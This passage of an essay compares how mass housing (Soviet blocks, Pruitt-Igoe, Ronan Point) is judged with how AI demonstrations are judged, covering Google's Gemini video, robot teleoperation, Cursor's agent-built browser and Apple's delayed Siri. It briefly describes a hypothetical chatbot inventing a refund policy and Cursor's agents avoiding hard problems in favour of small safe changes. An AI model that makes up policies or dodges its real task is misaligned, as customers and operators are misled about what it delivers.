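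A government decree of 1955 condemned "excesses" in design and demanded simplicity and economy. The result was the *khrushchevka*, a plain block, usually of five storeys, named after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The first specialised house-building factories opened in Leningrad in 1959. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was completing about 110 million square metres of housing a year, or over two million flats if we assume fifty square metres each. In Leningrad alone, 809,000 people moved into new buildings between 1966 and 1970. East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had their own versions of these blocks.

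Small design decisions matter more when a building is produced in series. A badly designed joint then lets water into every building that uses the design instead of a single villa, and a good kitchen layout benefits every household. The default configuration of an AI system has a similar reach, because millions of people get the same choices.

### What residents said about mass housing

Whether people liked these flats depended largely on where they had lived before. Many Soviet families came from communal flats, where several households shared a kitchen and bathroom. By the mid-1980s, 85 per cent of families had a flat to themselves, which fell short of the official target but changed daily life enormously. France had a severe housing shortage after the war. *Unités d'habitation* (Chatelan and Dragesco, 2016) mentions a shanty town at Nanterre with 14,000 people in the late 1950s, and another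 at Cornillon where nearly 4,000 people had neither sewers nor running water in 1963. Someone who moved from Cornillon to a dull concrete flat with a bathroom would probably have been very pleased.

A survey of new tenants partly measures how bad their old housing was. It can still help judge whether a government should have built the flats, because the old housing was the real alternative. But it is a poor test of the design, since almost any dry flat would have scored well.

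The sociologist Alice Kahl began surveying residents of Grünau, a large panel estate in Leipzig, in 1979, and other researchers have continued the surveys, which form an unusually long record. Most residents have said that they like living there, at least with some reservations, although the estate has a poor reputation among people who live elsewhere. When it was new, it offered central heating and hot water in a city whose older housing was falling apart. After German reunification, residents had more choice of where to live, and the estate lost about half its population. The later surveys therefore asked the people who had stayed. Their contentment is real, but it doesn't represent the opinion of everyone who ever lived in Grünau, because many of the least satisfied had presumably moved out.

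The comparison can also shift in favour of older housing over time. Forum urbain's *Livret REDIVIVUS*, a study of four modern neighbourhoods in and around Bordeaux, found that people appreciated several qualities of the housing by contrast with what builders produce today. Some of those qualities have since become impossible to provide. The same flat can benefit from comparison with a shanty town in 1960 and with a cramped new building in 2020.

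Residents sometimes like a feature that performs badly. Le Corbusier's block at Nantes, finished in 1955, gives each flat a *loggia*, a deep recessed balcony meant to shade the windows in summer. The typical flat faces east and west. An overhang blocks high midday sun from the south, but low morning and evening sun comes in underneath it. Houpert, Siret and Marenne (1999) analysed the loggia and concluded that its solar design did not suit these flats. They also surveyed the residents, who agreed that it had thermal defects but liked it anyway because they used it as a garden. An engineer who had only the temperatures would have recommended changing the loggia, and might have removed the part of the flat that people valued most. Relying only on the survey would have meant missing an overheating problem that better shading could reduce. Houpert and colleagues then looked for ways to fix the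 shading while respecting the block's design.

Averages can mislead here too. If 95 per cent of residents are satisfied on one estate and 45 per cent on another of the same size, the average is 70 per cent, which describes neither estate. An average can also hide differences within one development. In Montreal, Beck, Rowan and Teasdale studied twelve families living in stacked maisonettes, which are two-storey flats on top of one another. They found three types of family, each satisfied or dissatisfied for its own reasons. Twelve families are too few to show how common each type is, but the study shows that residents of one development may not share an opinion.

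The hardest problem is separating the effects of the building from the effects of everything that happens to it. If the landlord stops repairing the lifts and only the poorest tenants remain, a survey will find unhappy people in a modern block, but it won't be obvious that the block made them unhappy. According to *SMART FRENCH*, a French study of industrially produced architecture, a building's ability to keep people comfortable over the decades depends less on its intrinsic qualities than on how its owners manage and maintain it. One of its examples is a block in Berlin's Hansaviertel district whose private owners recently restored it to its original state, with some better insulation.

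Researchers can test this claim on standard series, where the same design stands in hundreds of places, but not on a single building like the Villa Savoye. If the blocks do well under one landlord and badly under another in a similar town, the design can't explain the difference. But if the same corner is damp everywhere, the design is probably the cause.

### Measuring buildings in use

*Post-occupancy evaluation* combines these kinds of evidence. Cantero gives the usual definition, which is the examination of how effective an occupied, designed environment is for the people who use it. One of the first groups to do this formally was the Building Performance Research Unit at the University of Strathclyde, where Tom Markus and colleagues evaluated about fifty Scottish schools in the late 1960s. Methods vary, but a thorough evaluation goes roughly like this:

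1. The researchers find out what the designers intended, from the drawings, the client's brief and any predictions of energy use.
2. They wait until people have settled in, preferably for a full year, so that they see the building in both winter and summer.
3. They send a questionnaire to all the occupants and interview some of them at length.
4. They watch how people use the rooms, and measure things that people can't report accurately, such as temperature, air leakage and energy use.
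5. They compare the results with the original intentions and with other buildings, look for the causes of any differences, and report back to the owner and designers.

If researchers don't write down the intentions first, they can easily decide afterwards that whatever happened was the plan. Using both surveys and measurements also helps them correct mistakes in interpreting either one. If office workers complain of cold when the thermometer shows 21 degrees, the complaint is still valid, but may be about a draught. In that case, turning up the heating would waste money without helping.

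Some studies add records that cover every resident. For a new housing development at La Grand'Mare in Rouen, the catalogue of the Archives nationales (1996) lists an exploratory survey in 1970, a report on how the planning decisions were made, an exhaustive study of population records, a psychosociological study and a further survey in 1973. Population records don't show what residents think of their homes, but they include people whom interviewers never reach, so researchers can check whether the people they interviewed resemble the rest.

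The best-known programme to measure buildings in use is probably PROBE, a British series of post-occupancy studies that Bill Bordass, Adrian Leaman and colleagues carried out between 1995 and 2002. They surveyed occupants, tested how much air leaked through the walls and worked out what the energy was used for. In a 2012 paper on predicted and actual energy use, Anna Carolina Menezes and colleagues say the programme covered 23 buildings, and they summarise its finding as a warning that actual consumption will usually be about twice the prediction. They also cite early results from CarbonBuzz, a database to which British firms submit their figures, showing that buildings used on average between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much energy as predicted.

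The PROBE buildings were showcases, not a random sample. The *Building Services Journal*, a trade magazine, had featured them as exemplary designs before anyone had a year of meter readings. We can't assume that ordinary buildings miss their predictions by the same factor. Their designers may be less skilled, which could widen the gap, but ambitious low-energy designs start from lower predictions, which are easier to exceed. CarbonBuzz has a different bias, because firms choose whether to send in their data.

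Much of the gap came from what the predictions left out. Designers' calculations for British building regulations covered heating, cooling, hot water and lighting, but not computers, lifts or catering. They also assumed standard working hours, while in real offices people stay late and leave equipment running overnight. Menezes and colleagues monitored the lighting, office equipment and catering in one densely occupied office building, then put the measured values into the energy model in place of the standard assumptions. The model's prediction came within 3 per cent of the building's actual electricity use.

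That is only one building, and the researchers had its real data, so we shouldn't expect such accuracy at the design stage. Still, it suggests that the model's physics was mostly right and its assumptions about users were wrong. A test of an AI system can go wrong in the same way if the scoring is accurate but the tasks are not the ones people bring. The designers of the PROBE buildings had little chance to discover their mistakes, because architects and engineers normally leave when a building opens, and few clients pay them to come back and read the meters.

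## What a notorious failure shows: Pruitt-Igoe and Ronan Point

Architects may not go back to read the meters, but they do hear about a building that fails badly enough to reach the newspapers. Pruitt-Igoe, a public housing project in St Louis, Missouri, and Ronan Point, a tower block in east London, are probably the two best-known failures of modern mass housing. Critics have used Pruitt-Igoe to condemn modern architecture as a whole. But neither is any more typical than the Villa Savoye. People remember Pruitt-Igoe because the authorities blew it up, and Ronan Point because a corner of it fell down. They can't show how often modern housing fails, but they can teach us a lot if somebody works out why they failed. Investigators did this fairly quickly for Ronan Point, while people are still arguing about Pruitt-Igoe.

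### Thirty-three identical blocks

*The Pruitt-Igoe Myth* (Bristol, 1991) traces the project to the Housing Act of 1949, which gave American cities federal money to clear slums and build public housing. White middle-class families were leaving St Louis for the suburbs, and officials worried about property values downtown. They planned to clear the slums around the centre, sell much of the land cheaply to private developers, and rehouse the displaced residents in public projects. Pruitt-Igoe took up 57 acres of the black ghetto north of downtown. It was to have about 2,700 flats for 15,000 people, at a higher density than the slum it replaced.

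Pruitt-Igoe's architects, Leinweber, Yamasaki & Hellmuth, first proposed a mix of towers, medium-height blocks and low buildings without lifts. The city's housing authority accepted this plan, but it cost more per flat than federal rules allowed, and a federal official then insisted on 33 identical eleven-storey blocks. The Korean War had pushed up prices, Congress was hostile to public housing, and further cuts removed the play areas, landscaping and ground-floor toilets. The political scientist Eugene Meehan later found that doorknobs and locks had broken on first use and that the wind had blown windowpanes out of their frames.

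The architects tried to make up for some of this inside the blocks. The lifts stopped only at every third floor, where residents stepped into a long glazed gallery and walked to their flats. Laundries and storerooms opened off the gallery, which was supposed to work as a small neighbourhood. *Architectural Forum* called the design "the best high apartment" of the year, according to *‘Excavating’ Pruitt-Igoe using space syntax* (2021). The magazine was judging drawings, since it published its praise in 1951, three years before the project opened.

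The first tenants seemed pleased, because even a cheaply built flat was much better than the housing they had left. Occupancy reached 91 per cent in 1957 and then fell. Bristol attributes the fall mainly to the housing market. Developers had built too many cheap suburban houses, which freed private housing in the city for black tenants who had previously had little choice. Many preferred it to a public project. Under the 1949 Act, the housing authority had to pay for repairs out of rents, so each empty flat left less money for lifts and broken windows. The tenants who stayed were increasingly the poorest, and vandalism and violent crime increased.

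Federal grants from 1965 had little effect, and a nine-month rent strike in 1969 used up more of the authority's reserves. By 1971 occupancy was below 35 per cent, according to Żuk's *What Happened in Pruitt-Igoe?*. On 16 March 1972 the authorities began a trial demolition in the middle of the site to find out whether explosives or a wrecking ball would be cheaper. They finished demolishing the project in 1976.

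### The "death" of modern architecture

Charles Jencks, the critic who objected to the canon of white villas, helped make Pruitt-Igoe the most famous of modern architecture's failures. He opened *The Language of Post-Modern Architecture* (1977) by announcing that modern architecture had died in St Louis on 15 July 1972, at 3.32 pm "or thereabouts". Slessor (2022), in *Reports of modernism's death turned out to be greatly exaggerated*, treats the exact time as a knowing joke, but many readers took the claim itself seriously.

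Jencks got several details wrong. According to Pruitt Igoe Now's *The Unmentioned Modern Landscape*, demolition had begun in March, and the famous photograph shows block C-15 coming down on 21 April. Even the federal housing department, which had decided to demolish the blocks, repeated the July date (HUD 2014). That date may come from the end of the first stage of demolition, which Żuk places on 15 July. Jencks also wrongly gave the blocks fourteen storeys and ironically praised them for play space that the budget cuts had removed.

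His most important mistake was to say that Pruitt-Igoe had won an award from the American Institute of Architects. It never won a prize, but an earlier St Louis project by the same architects won two, and at some point people seem to have confused the projects. The supposed award made a standard product look like a showcase. If critics believed that the profession had honoured these blocks as some of its best work, the blocks' failure would look like a failure of the profession's ideals. It would be much weaker evidence against those ideals if federal officials had cut back the design to meet a price.

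Jencks linked the project to Le Corbusier's ideas about cities and to a hope that good design would produce good behaviour. Bristol replies that Minoru Yamasaki, the partner who defended the towers in print, was no utopian. In 1952 he debated Catherine Bauer, the housing campaigner who had helped with the Museum of Modern Art's exhibition twenty years earlier. Yamasaki wrote that low buildings at low density were "unquestionably more satisfactory", and defended towers only because slum land was expensive. Bauer answered that the city could have built public housing on the outskirts instead.

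The architect Oscar Newman gave a more precise explanation in *Defensible Space* (1972). He argued that people look after and watch over a space when they feel it belongs to them. The corridors at Pruitt-Igoe were long and out of sight of the flats. The entrances faced large open areas, so tenants had no control over who came in. Nobody felt responsible for these places, and vandals and gangs took them over. Unlike Jencks's announcement, Newman's claim can be tested: he thought architects could reduce crime by dividing shared space so that each part clearly belonged to a few households.

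### Did the design do any harm?

Bristol calls the architectural explanation a myth, and considers design "probably the least important" of several causes. She argues persuasively that the causes are very hard to separate. All thirty-three blocks had the same landlord, repair policy, location and segregated, increasingly poor population, so as evidence about the design they are closer to one trial than to thirty-three. The sociologist Lee Rainwater, whose team studied life in the project at length during the 1960s, concluded that violence and vandalism were understandable responses to poverty and discrimination. He thought better housing would do little for the residents unless their incomes also rose.

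However, Bristol does not show that the design was harmless. Much of her paper is about who chose it, not what it did to the people living there. If federal officials forced the towers on Yamasaki's firm, the architects deserve less blame, but the residents had to live in the towers either way. Some of the harm can also be explained without any theory about poverty. She quotes a 1965 article in which *Architectural Forum* took back its earlier praise. Three children had fallen from windows before anyone fitted grilles, and exposed steam pipes often caused severe burns. Residents called the galleries "gauntlets" because gangs attacked people there, and the lifts left them no way to avoid walking through. She also says that the firm was insensitive to the possible effects of its fashionable features.

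The design and the lack of money probably made each other's effects worse. A broken lift is a serious problem for a family on the tenth floor, and two-storey terraces don't need lifts. A richer landlord might have run the same towers tolerably well, and the same poor landlord might have coped with terraces. If so, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the failure was due to design, because removing either cause could have prevented much of the damage.

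The best evidence that design mattered is a comparison with Carr Square Village, a low-rise project next door. *Creating Defensible Space* (Newman, 1996) makes this comparison and also includes a graph of crime rising with building height. Carr Square had similar residents but stayed full and largely free of trouble, which is hard to explain by poverty or the neighbourhood alone. But this is only one pair of projects, and a full project collects more rent to spend on repairs. Tenants with any choice may also have chosen Carr Square, leaving Pruitt-Igoe with tenants who had no alternative.

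Newman also cited an experiment at Pruitt-Igoe itself, in which a chain-link fence went up and only the building's residents got keys to the gate. In principle this is a better test than comparing two projects, because the tenants and the landlord stay the same, but Urban Omnibus' *Do You Feel Secure?* is sceptical about the result. It seems likely that the design made life at Pruitt-Igoe more dangerous, but much less likely that it would have emptied the project without the shortage of money. The evidence does not support a claim as strong as "probably the least important".

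As The Avery Review observes, scholars have mostly stopped treating modernist design as the main cause of failures like this one. Modernism still has fierce critics, though. In *A Critical History of Architectural Modernism*, Buras, Katona and colleagues (2025) mention Pruitt-Igoe only in passing and blame the whole movement. They argue that human brains evolved to process the patterns of nature, such as shapes that repeat at several sizes. Plain modern façades lack these patterns, and they say this lack causes stress and even headaches. They conclude that nobody can make meaningful urban places in modernist styles.

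This argument has the advantage of not resting on one demolished project. But it predicts trouble almost everywhere people live among plain façades. Most residents surveyed at Grünau in Leipzig, however, said they liked living there. Even if bare walls are tiring to look at, they would not explain why tenants abandoned one plain estate and stayed in another.

### How a corner of Ronan Point fell down

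Ronan Point had 22 storeys of flats on a concrete base. The contractor, Taylor Woodrow-Anglian, built it from large factory-made panels under licence from the Danish firm Larsen and Nielsen. Like the Soviet panel blocks, it had no frame, so the walls held up the floors. Residents began moving in during March 1968.

At about 5.45 am on 16 May, gas exploded in a flat on the eighteenth floor. The official inquiry found that the gas had leaked through a faulty nut on the cooker's supply pipe, and that a tenant had lit it with a match. According to *What went wrong and why* (1968), a summary of the inquiry report in the trade magazine Building, the blast blew out an outer wall that was carrying the floor above. That floor fell, followed by the walls and floors higher up, and their weight broke the floors below one after another, down to the base. The inquiry called this *progressive collapse*,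 meaning that the failure of one part brings down others until the damage is out of all proportion to the original accident.

Five people died. The tenant in the kitchen was knocked over but escaped with minor burns, which suggests the explosion was small. Apps and Brack report in *The LPS files*, an investigation for the magazine *Inside Housing*, that the contractor at first claimed a pressure of 600 pounds per square inch, but engineers later put it at about three. They also found evidence that an electrical fault, not a match, may have started the explosion. The cause matters a great deal for the tenant's reputation but less for other buildings, because any explosion of that size could have knocked out the wall.

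The housing minister, Anthony Greenwood, told Parliament that November that the inquiry had found the collapse inherent in the design and not the result of bad workmanship (Hansard, 1968). The joints lacked enough steel to tie the panels together, and the layout gave the load no other route to the ground once a wall had gone. Losing a piece of outer wall would be much less serious in a framed tower, so the collapse is poor evidence against the framed buildings of the International Style.

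### Why engineers worried about the other blocks

An engineer who knew how the joint worked could see, without waiting for a second collapse, that any block with the same joint and a similar layout might lose its corner if an explosion removed a wall, no matter how rich its tenants were or how good its landlord was. In August 1968 the government had councils cut off the gas to about fifty blocks, and by November it expected to have perhaps 200 appraised. The inquiry recommended checking every large-panel block over six storeys. Engineers were to see whether the blocks could withstand a pressure of five pounds per square inch, or half that if they had no gas.

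In the Commons debate, both Greenwood and an opposition spokesman pointed out that similar blocks had stood successfully all over Europe. That was decent evidence that such blocks could cope with ordinary weather and use, but weak evidence about explosions unless some of them had been through one.

The warning applied more to some panel blocks than to others. The Building Research Establishment's *The structure of Ronan Point and other Taylor Woodrow–Anglian buildings* (1985) counted 46 other blocks over six storeys with a joint like Ronan Point's. Another 43, built later, had a bigger joint with interlocking steel, and independent consultants had checked the design. The report urged owners of the older type to appraise the joints in any block of 14 storeys or more, where the lower joints carry the most weight. Owners of the newer type needed to do so only if they wanted extra reassurance.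 The same company had built both types with the same general system, so a tenant would have learned little about the risk from the company's name alone.

Workmanship was harder to generalise about than design. In 1984 consultants found gaps in the mortar and concrete of many joints at Ronan Point, and Apps and Brack report that workers had stuffed joints with newspaper and tin cans. Blocks built from the same drawings share a joint design, but a careless crew may fill one joint properly and skip the next. One firm of consultants therefore told the council to confirm that five similar blocks had the same defects before planning repairs there.

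Still, the council had good reason to look. Apps and Brack uncovered a government technician's 1964 report on a site in Rugby, where another company was using a similar system. The technician found four or five inadequate joints on one floor alone and blamed poor training and supervision. The report never reached the ministry. Crews elsewhere worked under much the same pressures, with pay that depended on speed, so similar defects were likely, though nobody could know which joints had them.

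The inquiry also found a "blind spot" that went beyond any one contractor. Designers had assumed that a building must be safe if it complied with the regulations. A draft note to the prime minister, published in The National Archives' *Ronan Point collapse*, admitted that the government had launched its drive for factory-made housing without enough examination by structural engineers. As far as officials could tell in 1984, the ministry had never followed up by asking councils to report what they had done to each block (Hansard, 1984).

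### When one failure generalises

A single failure is evidence about other copies when its cause is something the copies share. The collapse at Ronan Point had several causes, each relevant to a different group of buildings. The faulty nut could affect any cooker with the same fitting, including one in a Victorian terrace, and officials banned the type until they had tested it. The weak joint affected only blocks built with it, while the gap in the regulations affected tall panel blocks by any contractor who had relied on them.

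Which other places can learn from Pruitt-Igoe depends on whose explanation of its failure is right. If Jencks was right, anyone in a modern block should worry. If Newman was right, the warning applies to buildings with long hidden corridors and open entrances, whatever their style. If Bristol is right about the money, it applies to any American housing authority that had to pay for repairs from falling rents, even one that owned only terraces. Researchers could compare these explanations by looking at which other projects declined, but not by looking at a photograph of the explosion.

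We can find a shared weakness without knowing how often it will cause a disaster. The engineers at Ronan Point learned what was likely to happen if a wall failed, but they could not learn from one collapse how often walls would fail. Apps and Brack say that no British panel block has had a fatal collapse since, although England still had 740 high-rise ones in 2025. Councils strengthened many blocks and removed the gas from many, so we can't infer from the record what would have happened if they had done nothing.

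One AI model may serve millions of people through products with different instructions, tools and settings, so it can be hard to tell which faults those products share. Suppose a shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop doesn't offer. If the shop had given it an out-of-date policy, other companies that use the same model can probably ignore the incident. But if the model tends to invent a policy whenever it can't find one, they should all check their own chatbots, as the owners of the 46 blocks had to check their joints. Engineers can try to tell which explanation is right by repeating the customer's request with the policy corrected, then with another company's instructions, and then with a different model. They need to run each version many times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A screenshot of the original conversation isn't enough to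 identify the cause, because it usually leaves out the instructions and settings.

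## What AI demonstrations show

A company's video of its AI system's best answer can leave out as much as a screenshot of its worst. The company picks the task and can publish one attempt out of many. Its staff can give the system hints or edit the recording. They can also spend far more on computing than a customer would, or use a model that customers can't get. None of this has to be dishonest, and a demonstration may still be impressive after we allow for it. But a viewer can rarely tell from the video which of these things the company did.

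### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which Gemini appeared to watch a person draw, handle objects and do tricks, and to answer their spoken questions immediately. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Gemini did not respond to voice or video. Google's staff had given it still frames from the footage and typed their questions.

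Google itself published much of this at the same time in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post by one of its creative directors that reproduced the prompts. To get Gemini to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors, Chen showed it three hand positions together, with the hint that it was a game. For a trick with a ball under one of three cups, he gave it a format for recording the ball's position, worked through two swaps with the answers filled in, and then asked for the third. He added that Gemini would not always get this right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes seemed to cause errors. For the geography game that Gemini seems to invent in the video, the prompt explained the rules and included a sample round with a wrong guess and a right one.

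Each of these aids removed part of the task. Someone watching a live cup game has to pick out the cups, follow the hands and remember where the ball went, whereas Gemini had to compare a few photographs and update a list of three items. Its correct answers are good evidence that it could do this, which was impressive at the time, but little evidence that it could follow a live game.

Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real" at a conference run by Fortune (2023). She said that the prompts and responses were real and that Google had disclosed shortening parts of the video. Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* quotes the footnote, which mentioned reduced delays and shorter answers. Both statements were true, but a viewer who read the footnote carefully would still have believed that Gemini could see and hear. A developer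 building an app around a live camera would have planned for a slower Gemini, even though nobody had shown it following live video at all. Google said it made the video partly to inspire developers, but Chen's post was a much better guide for them.

### Choosing among attempts

Chen admitted that the cup trick sometimes failed but did not say how often. Suppose a system succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and its maker tries *n* times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

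1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The maker therefore has about an 89 per cent chance of filming at least one success, even though the system fails four times in five.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99% |
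| 90% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

A viewer has to reason from the filmed success back to *p*. If the maker tried only once, a success is 4.5 times as likely from a system that works 90 per cent of the time as from one that works 20 per cent of the time, so it is decent evidence for the better system. If the maker tried ten times and kept the best attempt, a success is only about 1.1 times as likely from the better system, and the film shows little more than that *p* is above zero. If the maker doesn't say how many attempts they made, the viewer can't do this calculation.

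Real attempts are not quite independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail the same task every time. Suppose a system succeeds 40 per cent of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 20 per cent, but ten attempts at a randomly chosen task would produce a success only about half the time. Repetition therefore helps less than the formula implies. The choice of task matters more, because a company that knows which tasks the system can do can take its examples from those. Staff also tend to reword a prompt after it fails, so the tenth attempt may have a better chance than the first.

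A customer can sometimes select among attempts too. A system with a 20 per cent success rate needs five attempts on average to succeed once, which may be fine for a programmer whose automated tests show whether the code works. The same success rate is useless to someone asking about a dose of medicine, who would already need to know the right answer to pick it out of five.

### Robots and their operators

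Human help is especially hard to spot in films of robots, because a person in another room may be steering. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a film and article from a small outlet, checked how six manufacturers labelled ten of their own videos. Three videos, all by Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One had partial labels, five had none, and Token Runner could not check the last. Without a label, viewers can't tell whether the robot was acting autonomously, which is the main thing the video is supposed to show.

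When the *Wall Street Journal* tested NEO, a household robot made by 1X, in October 2025, an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled it. Bernt Børnich of 1X replied to a reviewer that all the actions labelled as AI were fully autonomous. The company says on its page that NEO works autonomously by default, and that customers can schedule an expert to guide it through chores it doesn't know. An operator can be part of the product, so a film of NEO under an operator's control could accurately show what a customer gets. But customers would want to know about the operator, since they might not like a stranger operating a robot in their kitchen.

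In September 2026 Figure reported success rates for its robots in thirty homes they had never seen, counting any attempt in which a person had to step in for safety as a failure. First training the model on videos of people raised the success rate from 9 to 56 per cent. Figure chose the tasks and measured the results itself. Even so, a buyer learns far more from the 44 per cent failure rate than from a film of the robot folding a towel.

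### A browser built by hundreds of agents

In January 2026 the coding company Cursor announced that a large group of AI agents had built a web browser in about a week. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works", and his post drew more than six million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). In the developer's own account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that hundreds of agents worked at once and wrote over a million lines of code. Some planned the work and handed out tasks, others carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

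Nobody had to guide the agents during that week, but people had done a lot of work beforehand. In Cursor's first design, all the agents were equals and claimed tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. After Cursor changed how the agents shared the file, they avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. Lin wrote that it took extensive experimentation to find instructions that made the agents coordinate well, and that the instructions mattered more than the choice of model or the software around it. A customer who gave the same model the same goal without those instructions could expect a worse result.

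The run also used a great deal of computing. Lin mentions trillions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, but gives no cost. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, each trillion would cost a million dollars.

On 16 January a developer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the current version of Cursor's browser would not compile into a working program. None of the previous hundred saved versions compiled cleanly either. The post proposed that, at a minimum, the browser should compile and display a trivial web page. Cursor soon added build instructions. Three days after the criticism, Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Pages were legible and looked mostly right, though Google's search button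 had a huge plus sign near it.

The two reports are compatible, because the code and instructions changed between them. Together they are fairly good evidence for Truell's claim that the browser "kind of works", but that evidence exists only because outsiders could download the code and Cursor then explained how to run it. The reports do not make the browser a product, and Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

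The choice of task also helped. Willison had predicted that AI would build a browser by 2029, partly because browsers come with large public sets of tests that make the work much easier. He also found official web specifications in Cursor's project, where the agents could consult them. Most companies' internal software has no tests or specifications as thorough, so the same agents may do less well on it than their success with a browser suggests.

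By 27 January, embedding-shapes had built another browser in three days with a single coding agent. Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it had about 20,000 lines of code and could display ordinary web pages. A skilled person was steering this time, and the two browsers may not be equally capable. But the result suggests that building a basic browser didn't require hundreds of agents, although viewers of Cursor's demonstration could easily have assumed that it did.

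### Apple's missing Siri

Cursor's browser existed, but Apple promoted a version of its assistant, Siri, before releasing it. At its conference in June 2024, Apple showed a more personal Siri that would understand what was on a user's phone and carry out actions inside apps, as part of a set of features called Apple Intelligence. Apple advertised the new Siri when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, then delayed it in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements after they had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

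Buyers sued within weeks, alleging false advertising and unfair competition (Axios, *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*, 2025). Apple agreed in 2026 to pay $250 million, and a judge approved the settlement in July (Miller, *Apple Siri settlement*, 2026). American buyers of any iPhone 16 or an iPhone 15 Pro between June 2024 and March 2025 can claim $25 per device, which may rise to $95. The deadline is 21 December 2026 (Levine, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*, 2026). Apple did not admit wrongdoing and said it had settled to stay focused on its products (Fortune, 2026). In a separate suit led by South Korea's National Pension Service, shareholders claim that the delays cost them billions. Apple has asked the court to dismiss it and called the link between fraud and its falling share price "a massive and unsupported leap" (AppleInsider).

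Because Apple settled, the case doesn't establish that the advertisements broke the law, but the delay is not in dispute. Engadget's *Apple will pay $250 million for failing to deliver its AI-powered Siri* reports that Apple gradually released other parts of Apple Intelligence, including text editing and image generation, but that the personal Siri had not arrived almost two years after the demonstration. Shortly before Apple's June 2026 conference, AppleInsider expected the personal Siri in iOS 27, the next version of the iPhone's software. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in 2024 to use that Siri would therefore have waited until well into the phone's normal life.

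Architects often exhibit unbuilt designs, as some did in the 1932 exhibition, and viewers can easily see that a cardboard model is not a building. But a film of a phone screen looks much the same whether or not the feature is finished, so viewers have to rely on a caption and on the company's estimate of when the work will be done.

### The law on mock-ups

In 1965, the United States Supreme Court decided a case about a staged demonstration of shaving cream. Colgate-Palmolive had advertised Rapid Shave on television by spreading it on what looked like sandpaper and shaving the surface clean in one stroke. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it. Real sandpaper of that kind had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved, and on the televisions of the day it would have looked like plain coloured paper. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, objected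 to both the false impression of speed and the hidden plexiglass.

The only issue before the Supreme Court was the use of plexiglass in place of sandpaper. Colgate argued that buyers care whether a product does what the advertisement shows, not how it was filmed. Chief Justice Earl Warren assumed for the sake of argument that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper and that Colgate had tested this honestly, but he still ruled against the company. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co*, Warren (1965) explained that Colgate had told viewers they were seeing the proof for themselves and did not have to take the seller's word. That was false, and it could persuade people to buy. He compared it to inventing a testimonial from a respected source, which is deceptive even when the product is good.

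The ruling does not ban props. Warren accepted that an advertiser could film happy actors eating mashed potato in place of ice cream, because nobody would take the scene as a test, but the advertisement could not invite viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture while they were looking at potato. He was unmoved by the complaint that honest demonstrations are sometimes impractical on television, and wrote that if so, television was the wrong medium for that kind of commercial.

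Hsiao's defence of the Gemini video resembles Colgate's argument, since the answers were real and only the presentation differed. Under Warren's reasoning that would not be enough, because viewers thought they were watching Gemini handle live speech and video. Google could argue more persuasively that it published the real method at the same time, though in a separate post, and that the video was not plainly selling anything viewers could buy that day. It is uncertain how much those points would help in court.

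The ruling also does not cover the most common problem. Warren's opinion was about substituting a fake for the real thing, but a company that films ten real attempts and broadcasts the only good one has shown viewers a real test, without a mock-up. Other rules against misleading advertising may apply if the film implies that the result is normal.

### When one success is enough

For some purposes, this selection doesn't matter. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On 2 December Anthropic posted an internal model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

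The result would be just as true if either model had failed ten thousand times first. Readers don't need to know how many attempts were made or be able to use the model, because the argument is on the page and a checker can go through every step. A proof is an even better showcase than the Villa Savoye, because an error in any necessary step would stop it from passing, while the villa's leaks did not show in the photographs.

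The same reasoning applies to other results that people can check without trusting whoever produced them, such as a program that passes a thorough set of tests or a deciphered letter that makes sense throughout. It works less well for a business plan or a diagnosis, where an expert may take a long time to notice what is wrong. And a mathematician can't tell from a proof, even a perfect one, how often the model would help with her own problems or what it would cost her.

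Demonstrations can also correct people's expectations faster than routine tests do. Willison, who knew the field well, had guessed that an AI-built browser of roughly this quality would appear in 2029. After trying Cursor's, he wrote that he might have been off by three years. Bill Chen, an engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that people were excited because this was a practical example and not another benchmark score. He had an interest in saying so, since his company's model ran the project, but a fixed test can't easily reveal an ability that nobody thought to include. Governments therefore also have a reason to pay attention to single successes when the ability is dangerous.

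Developers also learn from showcases, much as architecture students learn by drawing a famous villa. Google's video gave them little to copy, but Chen's post included prompts they could adapt and at least one warning about where the prompts failed.

### How quickly a showcase becomes cheap

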